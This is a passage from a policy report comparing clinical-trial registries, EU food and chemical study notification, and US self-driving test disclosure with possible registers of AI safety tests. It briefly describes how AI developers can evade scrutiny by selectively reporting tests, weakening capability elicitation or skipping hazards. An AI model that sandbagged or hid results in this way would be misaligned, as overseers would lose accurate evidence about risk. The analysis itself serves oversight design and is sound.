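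The study still can't show that registration caused the fall. The trials were all registered from 2000 on and none were before, so anything else that changed around then would produce the same pattern. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less room for a new drug to help. The Institute had also become more closely involved in designing trials, and journals had started asking for fuller reports. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge these changes and say that the design does not allow causal conclusions.

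Of the 25 later trials in the study's tables, 18 had received their first funding before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so many of them must have enrolled participants before they registered there. Registration before publication could still have stopped investigators from changing the primary outcome at the last moment, but it is a weaker safeguard than registration before enrolment. Most of these trials therefore provide little evidence about the stricter rule that journals adopted in 2005.

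### How many sponsors reported on time

Compliance with the 2007 law is easier to assess, because the law sets a deadline that anyone can check against the registry. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked compliance under the 2017 rule in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*. They downloaded all 316,342 trial records then in the registry and used the rule's criteria to identify the trials that had to report. They excluded 666 trials with permission to report late and any trial whose status was unclear. By September 16, 2019, results were due for 4,209 of the remaining trials.

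| Outcome | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported within a year | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Reported late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Not reported | 1,523 | 36.2% |

The monthly figures had not improved since July 2018. Half of the trials took more than 424 days to report, 59 days over the limit.

Experience in running trials seemed to make a large difference to whether sponsors reported results on time. After adjustment for other differences, the quarter of sponsors with the most registered trials had about 12 times the odds of doing so as the quarter with the fewest. Companies had about three times the odds of universities and other sponsors outside industry and government. The US government did worst, reporting 31.4% of its trials on time. Many missing results probably reflect a lack of staff and routine rather than concealment, although the paroxetine case might suggest that companies are the main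 offenders.

This count was possible because sponsors are legally responsible for the accuracy of their own entries. A sponsor that appears overdue because it failed to correct a date has still broken the law, so outsiders can name it without first investigating the case. However, DeVito and colleagues had to leave out some trials, because the registry doesn't show whether a trial belongs to a confidential application for a new drug.

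They only checked whether results were present, so a sponsor could post poor or incomplete tables on time and count as compliant. However, earlier research had generally found that registry results were of high quality and in many respects more complete than those in journals.

### Enforcement up to late 2026

The FDA can fine a sponsor about $10,000 a day, a sum that rises with inflation. After 100 days, the fines for a single overdue trial would exceed the largest penalty for a violation of California's SB 53. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in over $4 billion by September 2019. By autumn 2026 their tracker's estimate had passed $120 billion, Undark reports, and the FDA had never imposed a fine.

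Formal warnings are also rare. The FDA first sends a private preliminary letter. If the sponsor doesn't respond adequately, the agency issues a public notice of noncompliance, which allows 30 days to correct the violation. In mid-2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of notices and penalties listed eight notices, the earliest dated April 2021, and no penalties. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports that two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma, received letters in October.

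On March 30, 2026, the FDA emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials to remind them that they must report results. Its analysis had found no results for 29.6% of trials very likely subject to this requirement. An independent tracker's figure was 21.5%, according to *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, a post by the trial transparency campaign TranspariMED.

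The two figures differ at least partly because it is hard to tell which trials the law covers. TranspariMED calls the law badly written and says the FDA has to search each trial's files to decide whether it is covered. Outsiders have the same trouble telling what SB 53 covers, because that depends on a computing total that companies don't have to publish.

Both figures are lower than the 2019 figure of 36.2%. Part of the fall may reflect the passage of time, since a trial no longer counts as missing once it reports, even if it does so four years late. Neither figure gives the share of trials that report within a year, which would be a fair test of whether sponsors have become more punctual.

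### What journals, laws, fines and trackers achieved

The journals' registration requirement had the quickest visible effect. The registry's staff counted 13,153 registered trials in May 2005 and 22,714 that October, a 73% increase around the journals' deadline, although the 1997 law had already been in force for years. Researchers needed publications for their careers, and editors could refuse a paper without going to court.

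But the condition affects only people who want to publish, and a company with an embarrassing trial can choose not to submit it. Editors also asked only for registration, not results, and *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* notes that investigators found selective reporting even among registered trials. Getting results reported therefore required a law.

The law seems to have helped once the 2017 rule clarified it. In *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, described a study he had co-written. Reporting had improved after the rule, especially for trials funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The NIH can withhold grants from researchers who don't report, which may explain the difference. However, the study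 compared periods before and after the rule, so it shares some of the weakness of Kaplan and Irvin's.

US law does not require results from every trial registered on ClinicalTrials.gov. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that 1,468 trials sponsored by those universities lacked results on the registry in October 2020, and that US law required results for only four of them. The number legally required to report was probably higher, because a US court had ruled in February 2020 that the law also applied to trials from 2007 to 2017, but most of the missing results were still not legally required.

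The effect of fines is unknown because the FDA hasn't imposed any, but sponsors threatened with one appear to comply. UAEM, a student-founded group that campaigns for access to medicines, has petitioned the agency to impose fines, though it describes the few notices so far as highly successful in getting results posted. The FDA's list shows a response letter for six of the eight notices.

Public trackers have partly taken over the regulator's work. The Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* lists overdue trials by sponsor, with the number of days each is late and the fines the government could have claimed. A small university team can maintain such a list because the registry is free to download and the deadlines are simple to calculate.

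Reminders may be the cheapest measure. Europe's drug regulator emailed investigators whose results were missing, and reporting rose substantially, even for very old trials, although the regulator had no power to compel them, according to Sensible Medicine's *The FDA has an invisible clinical trials problem*. TranspariMED had suggested a similar approach to the FDA and expects hundreds of missing results to appear. But Christopher Morten, a law professor at New York University, feared that the FDA's messages would be "more symbolic than substantive", and DeVito told Undark that he worried they might be a one-off. One advantage of the messages is that the FDA could ask sponsors to check whether the law applied to them, instead of having to establish this itself in each case.

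### Failures that remain

Late registration is common even where researchers know the rules. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials that finished measuring their primary outcome between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 698 of them (64%) in advance. The other 393 may have been conducted honestly, but a reader can't rule out that the investigators saw some data before declaring what they were looking for. US law is slightly laxer than the journals, allowing registration up to 21 days after the first participant enrols.

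Outcome switching persists because the registry records changes but doesn't prevent them. To detect it, someone has to compare the first version of an entry with the last one, and then with the article. This is slow, especially when the original entry was vague. A sponsor that registered "improvement in depression" can later choose almost any scale and measurement date without editing the entry.

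Missing results are the easiest of these failures to detect, yet regulators still haven't eliminated them. Among the California trials, 58% had results available somewhere within two years and 81% within five. Till Bruckner, the founder of TranspariMED, told Undark that companies have a financial motive to hide bad news, but he also described investigators who change laboratories without writing up their work, and others who think a small or negative study isn't worth posting. An AI registry would probably have missing results for all of these reasons, and a rule aimed only at deliberate concealment would miss a large part of the problem.

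### How far the comparison with AI testing holds

In both clinical trials and AI safety testing, a tester with something to sell runs several studies and decides which to publish. People who see the whole record may reach a different view from people who don't, as Turner did with the FDA's files and METR did when it read a fuller version of Anthropic's risk report.

Human uplift studies are the AI safety tests most like clinical trials. They have participants, a comparison group that works without the AI model, and a planned measure of success. They take weeks or months and cost enough that a developer won't run dozens and keep the best. A registry could treat them almost exactly as ClinicalTrials.gov treats drug trials.

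It is hard to run a medical trial in secret and then register it as new, because an ethics committee must approve a written protocol before anyone takes part, and hospitals, pharmacists and volunteers all know about the trial. But a developer can run an automated benchmark in an afternoon, look at the score, and register the test the next morning. The date on the entry would prove very little unless someone could also inspect the company's records.

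The number of tests is another difficulty. In a hypothetical case, a developer that runs 20 safety benchmarks on 50 saved versions of a model, with three prompts each, would have 3,000 results before release. Registering each one would make the few that matter hard to find. US law exempts the earliest, exploratory medical trials, which have a recognised definition, but AI testing has no such dividing line. If companies could exempt their own informal experiments, they would have the same freedom as under SB 53, where each company decides which tests count as formal assessments.

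A drug also stays the same over time. Paroxetine tablets sold today contain the same molecule as those in a trial ten years ago, so late results are still useful. Anthropic, by contrast, released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. Under a one-year deadline, the results for Fable 5 could appear after users had moved on to its successors. Even results published on time might describe a version that nobody outside the company had used.

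The FDA can refuse to approve a drug if the trials are inadequate, so companies have a strong reason to run good ones and show the agency the results. No regulator has to approve a frontier model in the same way before its release. AI developers also publish their own reports, so no journal editor can reject them.

Drug companies and AI developers can also have opposite incentives. A company testing whether a drug works hopes to find an effect, and it has some reason to test thoroughly because a small or careless trial will often miss one. An AI developer testing for danger usually hopes to find nothing, and a weak test makes that more likely. Registering the measure in advance would stop the developer from switching to a more flattering one, but the developer could still put little effort into elicitation, the work of bringing out the model's abilities. Testing for side effects is a better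 medical comparison, because a drug company also benefits from a trial too small or too short to find any. The planned sample size and length of follow-up give readers some idea of how hard the company meant to look. The corresponding facts for an AI test are the number of attempts, the tools and the hours that testers spent on elicitation.

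## European registers of food and chemical safety studies

Trial registries rely on sponsors to report their own trials. Under EU food law, both the sponsor of a safety study and the laboratory that carries it out must report it. EU chemicals law deals instead with tests that were never run. For each hazard on a fixed list, companies must submit a study or a reason for not having one.

### Glyphosate and the unpublished studies

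A company that wants to sell a new pesticide, food additive or genetically modified crop in the EU pays for the safety studies and submits them to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses the risk. The weedkiller glyphosate made this arrangement controversial. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. Later that year EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in humans, relying partly on company studies that the public couldn't read.

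In March 2019 the EU's General Court annulled two EFSA decisions refusing requests for studies of glyphosate's toxicity and carcinogenicity, according to Agence Europe's *EFSA should have published toxicity and carcinogenicity studies of glyphosate*. One of the requests dated from 2014.

By then the EU had nearly finished new legislation. According to Food Safety News' *EU rules on risk assessment come into force* (2021), the legislation was a response to a review of food law and a European Citizens' Initiative on glyphosate, a petition with more than a million signatures. Regulation 2019/1381, usually called the Transparency Regulation, has applied since March 27, 2021. EFSA now publishes the studies behind each valid application, except for details it agrees to keep confidential.

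But publishing what a company submits doesn't reveal what it held back. A company could order four feeding studies and submit only the three that went well. The Transparency Regulation therefore also requires companies to announce their studies in advance, under Article 32b, which it added to the General Food Law.

### Notices from the company and the laboratory

The European Union's amended General Food Law, *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), requires a company to notify EFSA of any study it commissions or carries out to support an application. The notice gives the study's title and scope, the laboratory, and the starting and planned completion dates. A laboratory in the EU must send its own notice with the same information and the name of the company that ordered the study. The law requires notice "without delay", which means before the study starts, according to EFSA's *The novel food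 application process* (2025).

When the application arrives, officials compare the studies in it with the notices. The penalty for a mismatch is mostly lost time.

| Problem | Consequence | When the process can resume |
|---|---|---|
| The application relies on a study that nobody announced | The application is invalid | Six months after the late notice, once the company resubmits |
| An announced study is missing from the application | The application is invalid | Six months after the company submits the study |
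| EFSA finds during its assessment that data from an announced study are missing | EFSA's deadline stops running | Six months after the company submits all the data |

The company can avoid each penalty by giving a valid justification.

The laboratory's notice matters most when a company wants to withhold a study. If a company orders four feeding studies and one shows liver damage, it might prefer that EFSA never hear of that study. The company can't hide it by staying silent if the laboratory has already notified EFSA. The company and the laboratory would have to agree to break the law before the study began, when neither knew the result. A laboratory depends on its clients and might do them a favour, but it gains little from the success of any one product.

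The law has some gaps. When a company runs a study in its own facilities, no independent party sends a notice. Laboratories outside the EU have to notify only where an agreement with their country provides for it. The duty to notify also depends on the study's purpose, so a company could call an early experiment general research and announce a formal study only once it expected a good result. Article 32b sets no penalty for a laboratory that fails to notify.

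EFSA publishes the notices only after it has received the application and decided which parts of the studies are confidential. If a company abandons a sweetener after a bad result and never applies, the public doesn't find out that the study existed. Drug trials, by contrast, appear in a public registry whether or not the sponsor seeks approval. Keeping the notices secret protects companies' plans for new products, but other researchers may unknowingly repeat the same study, including any animal testing.

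Once EFSA accepts an application as valid, companies have fewer grounds for secrecy. A company can request confidentiality for four kinds of information: how it makes the product, its commercial links, its sourcing and business strategy, and the product's exact composition. It must show that disclosure could significantly harm its interests. Even then, it can't withhold details of the manufacturing process or composition that are relevant to safety. California's SB 53, by contrast, lets a developer decide what counts as a trade secret in its report.

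### What happened to the first applications

Companies and laboratories had notified EFSA of 26,473 studies by November 2024, about two-thirds of them on pesticides (EFSA, 2024). EFSA has published less about what the matching uncovered, and the best evidence comes from novel foods, such as insect protein and new plant extracts.

Applicants struggled with the notification rules at first. EFSA terminated ten of 19 new applications at its first check, all for breaking these rules, according to a guest article in NutraIngredients (2023). In 60% of those cases, the notice was late.

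*The novel food evaluation process delays access to food innovation* (Le Bloch, Rouault and colleagues, 2025) reports 30 rejections under Article 32b among 292 applications submitted since 2018, or about 10%, but many of those applications came in before the rule applied. EFSA rejected 13 of the 55 applications submitted in 2021 (24%), 10 of 39 in 2022 (26%) and 7 of 34 in 2023 (21%). It had not yet rejected any from 2024, but this proves little because the count ended that October and a rejection took 297 days on average. All six researchers work for FoodChain ID, a consultancy, and argue that the approval process is too slow.

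Late or missing notices for fairly routine laboratory tests had caused over 60% of all terminations, according to NutraIngredients' *Novel Foods* (2023). These tests covered a product's identity and composition, including its impurities, and its physical and chemical properties. In 2023 EFSA exempted them from notification, along with tests that only check whether a measuring method works.

The exemption was sensible, since the rule was catching mostly clerical mistakes, but it reopened a small gap. A company can now measure impurities in ten batches and submit results from only the cleanest three, with no notices to reveal the other seven. Exempting routine AI tests would leave a much larger gap because developers run so many of them.

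The rejections don't show how many of the late or missing notices concerned results that a company wanted to hide. They also can't show whether companies have been deterred from withholding studies. If companies now submit unfavourable studies because they know a laboratory has announced them, there is no rejection to count.

Matching also produces false alarms. For pesticides, EFSA generates a report of notified studies, and national authorities check the application against it. According to industry slides published by EFSA (2022), such a report can include studies that obviously don't belong in the application, such as work on the same pesticide for a different purpose. Officials then have to tell irrelevant studies from suppressed ones, which is easier if each notice identifies the application the study is meant to support.

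In December 2024 the European Ombudsman closed a complaint from France about how EFSA and the European Commission penalise late notices for novel foods, finding no maladministration. The court rulings on EFSA's handling of studies have instead concerned public access to documents, in the glyphosate cases of 2019 and again in 2025 in *Case T-222/23, Arysta Lifescience v. European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)*.

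### Complete applications can still be weak

An application can include every study the company commissioned and still be of low quality. In its report on 2025, EFSA (2026) lists low-quality applications among the reasons it has to pause assessment deadlines and ask for more information. Its director, Kriz (2026), wrote to the French deputy Benoît Biteau that better applications combined with more capacity offered a credible way to clear the backlog of pesticide renewals.

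The law goes beyond matching in two ways. When there is serious controversy or conflicting results, the Commission can ask EFSA to commission its own studies to verify the evidence. Before a company renews an approval, it must tell EFSA which studies it plans, and EFSA consults the public on their design, so outsiders can object to a weak study before anyone has run it.

So far the public has shown little interest. Between March 2021 and November 2024, EFSA held 692 consultations on planned studies and newly validated applications, and received 56 comments. Its 131 consultations on draft pesticide assessments drew 1,079 comments, but 70% of those concerned two substances, glyphosate and metam. People evidently comment on products they already worry about. The same might happen with a register of AI tests, with many comments on the best-known models and almost none on the rest.

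### The list of tests under REACH

Notification can't help when nobody has done a study. The EU's chemicals law, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), addresses that problem. A company that makes or imports more than one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), and the law sets standard information requirements (Oertel, Maul and colleagues, 2017, *REACH Compliance*). Companies that register the same substance normally share their data and submit it jointly.

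The list grows with the amount each company handles. Every row below adds to the ones above it.

| Tonnes a year | Examples of what the company must add |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | Skin irritation, mutations in bacteria, short-term harm to water fleas |
| 10 or more | Effects of repeated doses over 28 days, short-term harm to fish |
| 100 or more | Effects of repeated doses over 90 days, harm to the unborn, build-up in fish |
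| 1,000 or more | Harm to the unborn in a second species, effects on fertility and offspring |

Regulators use tonnage as a proxy for exposure and as a rough guide to who can afford the tests. It is a crude measure, because a very toxic substance sold in small amounts needs fewer tests than a fairly harmless one sold in bulk. Similarly, a capable AI model can fall below a threshold based on computing power.

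A company can fill an item with a summary of a study, or with data from a closely related substance and an argument that the two behave alike. It can also waive the test for a reason the law allows, such as technical impossibility. For the more demanding animal tests, it must first propose the study and wait for ECHA's approval, which prevents unnecessary experiments. Readers can therefore distinguish a test that found nothing from one that a company has only planned or has decided not to run.

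ECHA publishes most of this online, where anyone can look up a substance's classification and the results of studies on its toxicity and environmental effects. Companies can ask ECHA to keep the study summaries and details such as the substance's purity and tonnage band confidential, but they must justify the request. ECHA normally withholds the full composition of a mixture, the exact tonnage and the names of customers. Companies generally keep the original study reports, so outsiders can't always examine how the laboratory reached its result.

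### A completed item and a waived one

If a company registered a solvent at 300 tonnes a year, for example, it would have to cover the solvent's build-up in fish.

The company lists a completed study under "partition coefficient". The laboratory shook the solvent with water and octanol, an oily liquid that behaves somewhat like body fat, and measured how much of the solvent ended up in each. The entry gives the test guideline, the material tested, the year and the result as a logarithm, 1.2. The solvent was therefore about 16 times as concentrated in the octanol as in the water (10^1.2 ≈ 16).

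Under "bioaccumulation in fish", the company lists no study and says it waived the test because the partition coefficient was low. REACH allows this, and gives a logarithm of 3 or less (a ratio of at most 1,000) as an example of a low value. The waiver avoids killing fish to confirm that such a substance doesn't build up in fat.

A chemist can now check the waiver without access to the company's laboratory. The rule assumes that a substance accumulates only by dissolving in fat, so a company can't rely on the partition coefficient alone if the substance acts like a detergent or carries an electric charge in natural waters. If the solvent's structure suggests that it does either, the waiver fails. The waiver also depends on the completed study, so both entries are in doubt if the laboratory tested a purer material than the company sells.

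OpenAI gave a similar reason for skipping the viral-shell test on GPT-5.6, but under a standard it set itself, while REACH lists the acceptable reasons in advance.

### How good the entries are

Before ECHA issues a registration number, it checks that the company has filled in every required item. At this stage it doesn't assess the quality of the data or of the reasons for a waiver, and the company can start selling once its registration passes. Weak entries can therefore stay in the register for years.

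The German Environment Agency reviewed 1,814 chemical safety dossiers from the first registration deadline in 2010. It found that 58% failed at least one of the seven requirements it examined and 27% failed two or more. According to *REACH Compliance*, a report from the German environment ministry (BMUV), only one dossier clearly met all seven. The remaining 42% were too complicated to judge, often because the company had used data from a similar substance or waived a test. Two common failings were testing a material that didn't match the registered substance and following the wrong test guideline.

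A single bad item fails a whole dossier, so the figure of 58% sounds worse than it is. If each of the seven items had a 12% chance of failing, independently of the others, about 59% of dossiers would have at least one failure (1 − 0.88^7).

Later rounds of the German project counted individual items and examined waivers more closely. For substances registered at 100 to 1,000 tonnes, the German Environment Agency's *REACH Compliance* (2020) rated 45% of entries compliant, 24% non-compliant and 31% unresolved. These figures are averages over eight hazards, and the non-compliant share ranged from 9% to 46% by hazard. For substances above 1,000 tonnes, Food Packaging Forum's *Many REACH registrations non-compliant* gives interim results of 31% compliant and 32% non-compliant. Results were worse for the higher-tonnage substances, but these also have more demanding test requirements. The project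 assessed more than 3,800 dossiers in total, according to the German risk assessment institute BfR.

ECHA's own checks give higher failure rates. By the end of 2013, it had found fault with 69% of more than 1,000 dossiers, according to one of its directors in BfR's *Mind the gap*. In 2025 it sent companies 208 requests for more data after 214 compliance checks, according to Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026). But ChemLinked's *ECHA updates REACH evaluation statistics in 2025* (2026) notes that the agency mainly checks substances that may be hazardous or to which many people may be exposed. The German figures are a better guide to the register as a whole, and suggest that at least a quarter of entries on higher-volume substances are inadequate.

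The checks are slow but produce data. ECHA examined 15,500 registrations between 2009 and 2024, or 23% of the total, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025). The share was 34% for substances above 100 tonnes. In 2025, the agency assessed 241 replies to its requests, judged 70% sufficient and urged national authorities to act on the rest.

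A register also can't reveal missing information about a substance that was never registered. Inspectors in 29 countries carried out 2,603 checks on imports and found that one in three substances in mixtures lacked a required registration, according to CDX's *ECHA REF-12 Results* (2025). They had targeted products they already suspected, so the general rate is probably much lower. Customs records helped them find these cases. Anyone running a register of AI tests would likewise need a separate list of released models, such as the one SemiAnalysis compiled for Chinese developers, to see which were missing.

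These results are disappointing for a law with fixed requirements and a ban on selling unregistered substances, but the German reviewers could calculate them only because the requirements were fixed. They knew which seven items to look for in each of 1,814 dossiers and could count the failures. The reviewers who applied STREAM to three AI model reports had to supply their own checklist, because the developers had never agreed to one.

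### Study notification for chemicals

The EU is adding study notification to its chemicals rules. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2455* (2025), adopted in November 2025 and in force since January 1, 2026, sets up a common data platform on chemicals that will link the records of ECHA, EFSA and three other EU agencies. Article 9 provides for a database of study notifications. According to Freyr Solutions' *EU establishes common data platform on chemicals to centralize safety data management*, companies will have to tell ECHA when they commission new studies for regulatory purposes, and the database is due by November 2, 2027.

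This should close a gap in REACH. A company that ran two studies of the same hazard could report only the more favorable one, and a reader of the dossier would see nothing wrong. Advance notices would reveal the other study. It is too early to tell how well this will work, but lawmakers extended the idea to chemicals after more than four years of experience with it in food, during which it drew complaints.

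### Applying these rules to AI tests

Food law's double notice, one from the company and one from the laboratory, would suit AI tests that outsiders perform. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3-Codex described work by four outside bodies. If each had also announced its tests to a regulator, OpenAI could not have left one out without the regulator noticing. However, developers run most of their safety tests themselves, so there is no outside laboratory to send a second notice. A developer's staff could report a missing test, but that would be whistleblowing, which takes far more courage than filling in a routine form.

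The penalty would also need rethinking. A company can't sell a new pesticide or novel food in the EU without approval, so an invalid application keeps the product off the market. AI developers need no such approval. If they did, a six-month delay would be severe, since the model could be obsolete before the delay ended. Developers would have a strong reason to notify every test, but a regulator might hesitate to impose the delay for a clerical mistake.

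A required list like REACH's is easier to apply to AI, since it works even when the developer does all the testing. For each AI model, the developer would have to report a result for every listed hazard or give a reason for not testing it. If the list had included sycophancy, OpenAI would have had to state in April 2025 that it had no formal test for it.

Someone would first have to put sycophancy on the list, though. Chemists and regulators took decades to agree on hazards such as mutation and skin irritation and on standard ways to measure them. Even so, when REACH took effect in 2007, its list had no separate item for hormone disruption, which scientists had been warning about since the 1990s. AI researchers largely agree that developers should test whether models can help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. They agree less about loss of human control, where methods are still unsettled.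 The EU and California differ on whether a list should include manipulation of people.

Regulators could put a hazard on the list before anyone has agreed how to test for it. For example, readers would learn whether a developer had tested for emotional dependence, but "tested" might mean a month-long study with volunteers at one company and 50 automated questions at another.

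## Public disclosure of automated vehicle testing

Chemical companies in the EU must account for every hazard on a fixed list. American companies that test self-driving vehicles also have a list of safety topics, but they are not required to address it. Since 2017, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has tried to build a public record of testing from information that companies volunteer. California required testing companies to report a specific kind of event, but the resulting figures were easy to misread.

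Like AI developers, automated vehicle companies can usually launch without a regulator's approval. US carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. Those standards set no performance requirements for an automated driving system, the hardware and software that do all the driving without an attentive human.

### Self-assessments with no required content

In September 2017 NHTSA issued guidance covering 12 safety topics, including crashworthiness, cybersecurity and validation methods. It encouraged companies to publish a "voluntary safety self-assessment" explaining how they dealt with these topics. NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template* gives an example of the summary a company might write about crashworthiness, but companies don't have to use it. NHTSA set "no stipulations regarding format or publication", and companies don't have to send the agency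 a copy. As with AI model reports, a company could discuss every topic without saying how many tests it ran or how many had poor results.

NHTSA said the documents were meant to show that companies were considering safety and working with the government, to encourage the industry to set its own norms, and to build public trust. A brochure written to reassure the public could serve most of these aims well.

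NHTSA's public index, the *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* page, lists 26 companies, with a warning that a listing is not an endorsement. Tesla isn't among them. The page only links to the documents, and NHTSA has removed the links for another nine companies, including Argo AI, Lyft and Uber, after they stopped working. Researchers would particularly want to find Uber's account of its safety practices because one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

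Most companies didn't submit assessments in the early years. Cathy Chase, who led a road safety group, said that at least 80 companies were reportedly testing automated vehicles but only 20 had submitted one (VentureBeat, 2021). New assessments have since become rare. NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (2025), a request to renew the scheme, lowered the number expected from 20 a year to four. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Seeks OMB Nod to Keep Tracking Self-Driving Safety Data* reports that four was the average over three years and that NHTSA declined to make the assessments mandatory.

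Readers learned from the documents how the systems were meant to work. Traffic Technology Today compared the first three, from Waymo, Ford and GM, and could tell that all three companies were testing vehicles that drove themselves only within a mapped part of a city. Readers found the documents less convincing as evidence of safety. John Simpson of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog compared Waymo's document to a marketing brochure in the group's *Companies’ Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments*. After 24 companies had submitted assessments, Michael Ramsey, an analyst at Gartner, told FreightWaves that some were fairly detailed but "more like marketing documents than a detailed engineering analysis".

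These are readers' impressions and include no count of how many documents gave test results or skipped a topic, so they are weaker evidence than the STREAM grades for AI model reports. A grader could use the 12 topics as headings but would have to invent a minimum for each, because NHTSA never set one.

### The AV TEST map

In June 2020 NHTSA announced the Automated Vehicle Transparency and Engagement for Safe Testing (AV TEST) Initiative. Its public website opened that September and showed where companies were testing. At launch, the site had data on 17 cities, and ten companies and nine states had signed up.

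A visitor could click on a location and see who was testing there, the type and number of vehicles, which streets they used, and how often. An entry could also describe the safety drivers' training and link to the company's self-assessment. But companies could choose which of these details to submit, as Fortuna (2020) pointed out. The fields NHTSA described did not include crashes, system failures or the purpose of a test.

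Participation in the AV TEST Initiative grew at first. NHTSA's *U.S. Department of Transportation Announces Expansion of AV TEST Initiative* reported 52 participating companies, governments and associations in January 2021, though VentureBeat said that Tesla, Baidu and Pony.ai had declined to provide data. By mid-2023 the initiative had 19 states and 38 other participants, according to FreightWaves' *NHTSA rejects call to make AV test reporting mandatory*.

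NHTSA estimated that taking part would cost each company only about $2,900 a year, for four hours of data entry a month. Companies that stayed away probably saw little benefit or didn't want the attention.

In 2023 an association of truck drivers asked NHTSA to make reporting mandatory, arguing that the voluntary scheme had not produced the safety data regulators needed. The agency replied in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023) that mandatory reporting and the collection of safety information were both outside the project's scope. This was odd, since its 2020 announcement had promised "other safety-related information", as FreightWaves noted.

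NHTSA also conceded that entries "may become stale", because a company could finish a test and never update its entry. The agency contacted participants whose entries were old and removed companies it knew had stopped testing. It also let participants take outdated entries off the public page by archiving them. These removals kept the map current but made it a poor historical record. Medical registries, by contrast, keep entries for finished and abandoned trials.

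Federal approval for AV TEST's forms was due to expire on June 30, 2026, according to NHTSA's *Automated Vehicle Transparency & Engagement for Safe Testing (AV TEST) Initiative*. It is unclear whether the agency renewed the approval.

### The AV STEP proposal

On January 15, 2025, NHTSA proposed a much more demanding programme, AV STEP, in *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025). The agency wrote that "too little transparency exists" about automated vehicles on US roads, and that the public had little information even on how many there were. AV STEP would also be voluntary, but companies that joined would have to submit detailed evidence.

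Vehicle manufacturers, developers of driving systems, fleet operators and system integrators could apply to the programme. Some would seek an exemption for vehicles that didn't meet federal standards. Others could already operate legally and would join to show their commitment to safety and openness. Step 1 was for vehicles with a trained person ready to intervene, and Step 2 was for vehicles without one.

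Every applicant would need an independent assessment. The assessor would choose the relevant industry standards, judge whether the company met each one fully, partly or not at all, and examine its reasons for any departure. The assessor would also review the company's safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. This review would have nine required parts, including whether the company had identified the risks comprehensively and whether the software it used to predict the vehicle's performance was accurate.

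NHTSA would have treated a favourable assessment as useful advice, but the assessment would not have guaranteed admission to the programme. Admission would not have meant that a vehicle was safe, because the agency thought existing test methods couldn't determine whether it was.

The public would have seen only part of this evidence.

| Subject | What NHTSA would receive | What it would publish |
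|---|---|---|
| Area and conditions of operation | Boundaries, speeds, planned number of vehicles and a full description of operating conditions | Most of this, with a summary of the conditions |
| Industry standards | The assessor's verdict on each relevant standard | Only the standards that the vehicles fully met |
| Safety case | The assessor's findings | Nothing specific |
| Activity after admission | Regular reports, and further reports after certain events | The number of vehicles, their zip codes and any vehicle recoveries, every quarter |
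| Distance driven | Several categories of mileage | Undecided |

NHTSA would also have published its decision on each application and the conditions it imposed. This would have improved on AV TEST, but the entry on standards had a serious flaw because it would have listed only those the vehicles met. If a standard was missing, the vehicles might have failed it or met most of it, or the assessor might have considered it irrelevant. Readers would not have known how many standards the assessor had checked.

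NHTSA withdrew the proposal in late June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the agency expected "sparse participation". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade body, had warned that the reporting burden would outweigh the benefits for most potential applicants. The National Safety Council wanted the programme to be mandatory instead. Commenters had also raised concerns about the independent assessor, which NHTSA considered essential to the programme.

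NHTSA said that other initiatives, including an expanded exemption programme, were meeting its goals. An exemption was probably the main practical benefit of AV STEP, and companies now had easier ways to get one. Dozens of participants had joined AV TEST because it required very little, but the industry indicated that few companies would join AV STEP, which required enough evidence to be useful.

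Mandatory federal rules may still follow. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports that the government's July 2026 regulatory agenda included an early-stage rulemaking on performance assessments for automated driving systems and another on incident reporting.

### California's disengagement reports

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has run a testing programme since 2014. Its rules required companies with a human test driver in the vehicle to report their mileage and disengagements every year, with a brief reason for each disengagement. Under the legal definition quoted in *Developing IncidentUI* (2023), a disengagement occurs when the automated mode switches off because the system has detected a failure, or because the test driver has to take over for safety. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) explains that the state wanted to learn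 how often the system ran into problems that made it unable to complete the driving task.

The DMV describes the disengagement reports as records of individual companies' activity, not as comparisons between companies. The best rate in 2019 was 76 disengagements per million miles, or about one every 13,000 miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that regulators could, on the face of it, turn such a rate into a safety requirement, but it advises caution because the reports didn't record the type of road, the threshold at which a system disengaged could change, and companies reported in different ways. The reports also left out simulations and tests on private roads or in other states, according to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026).

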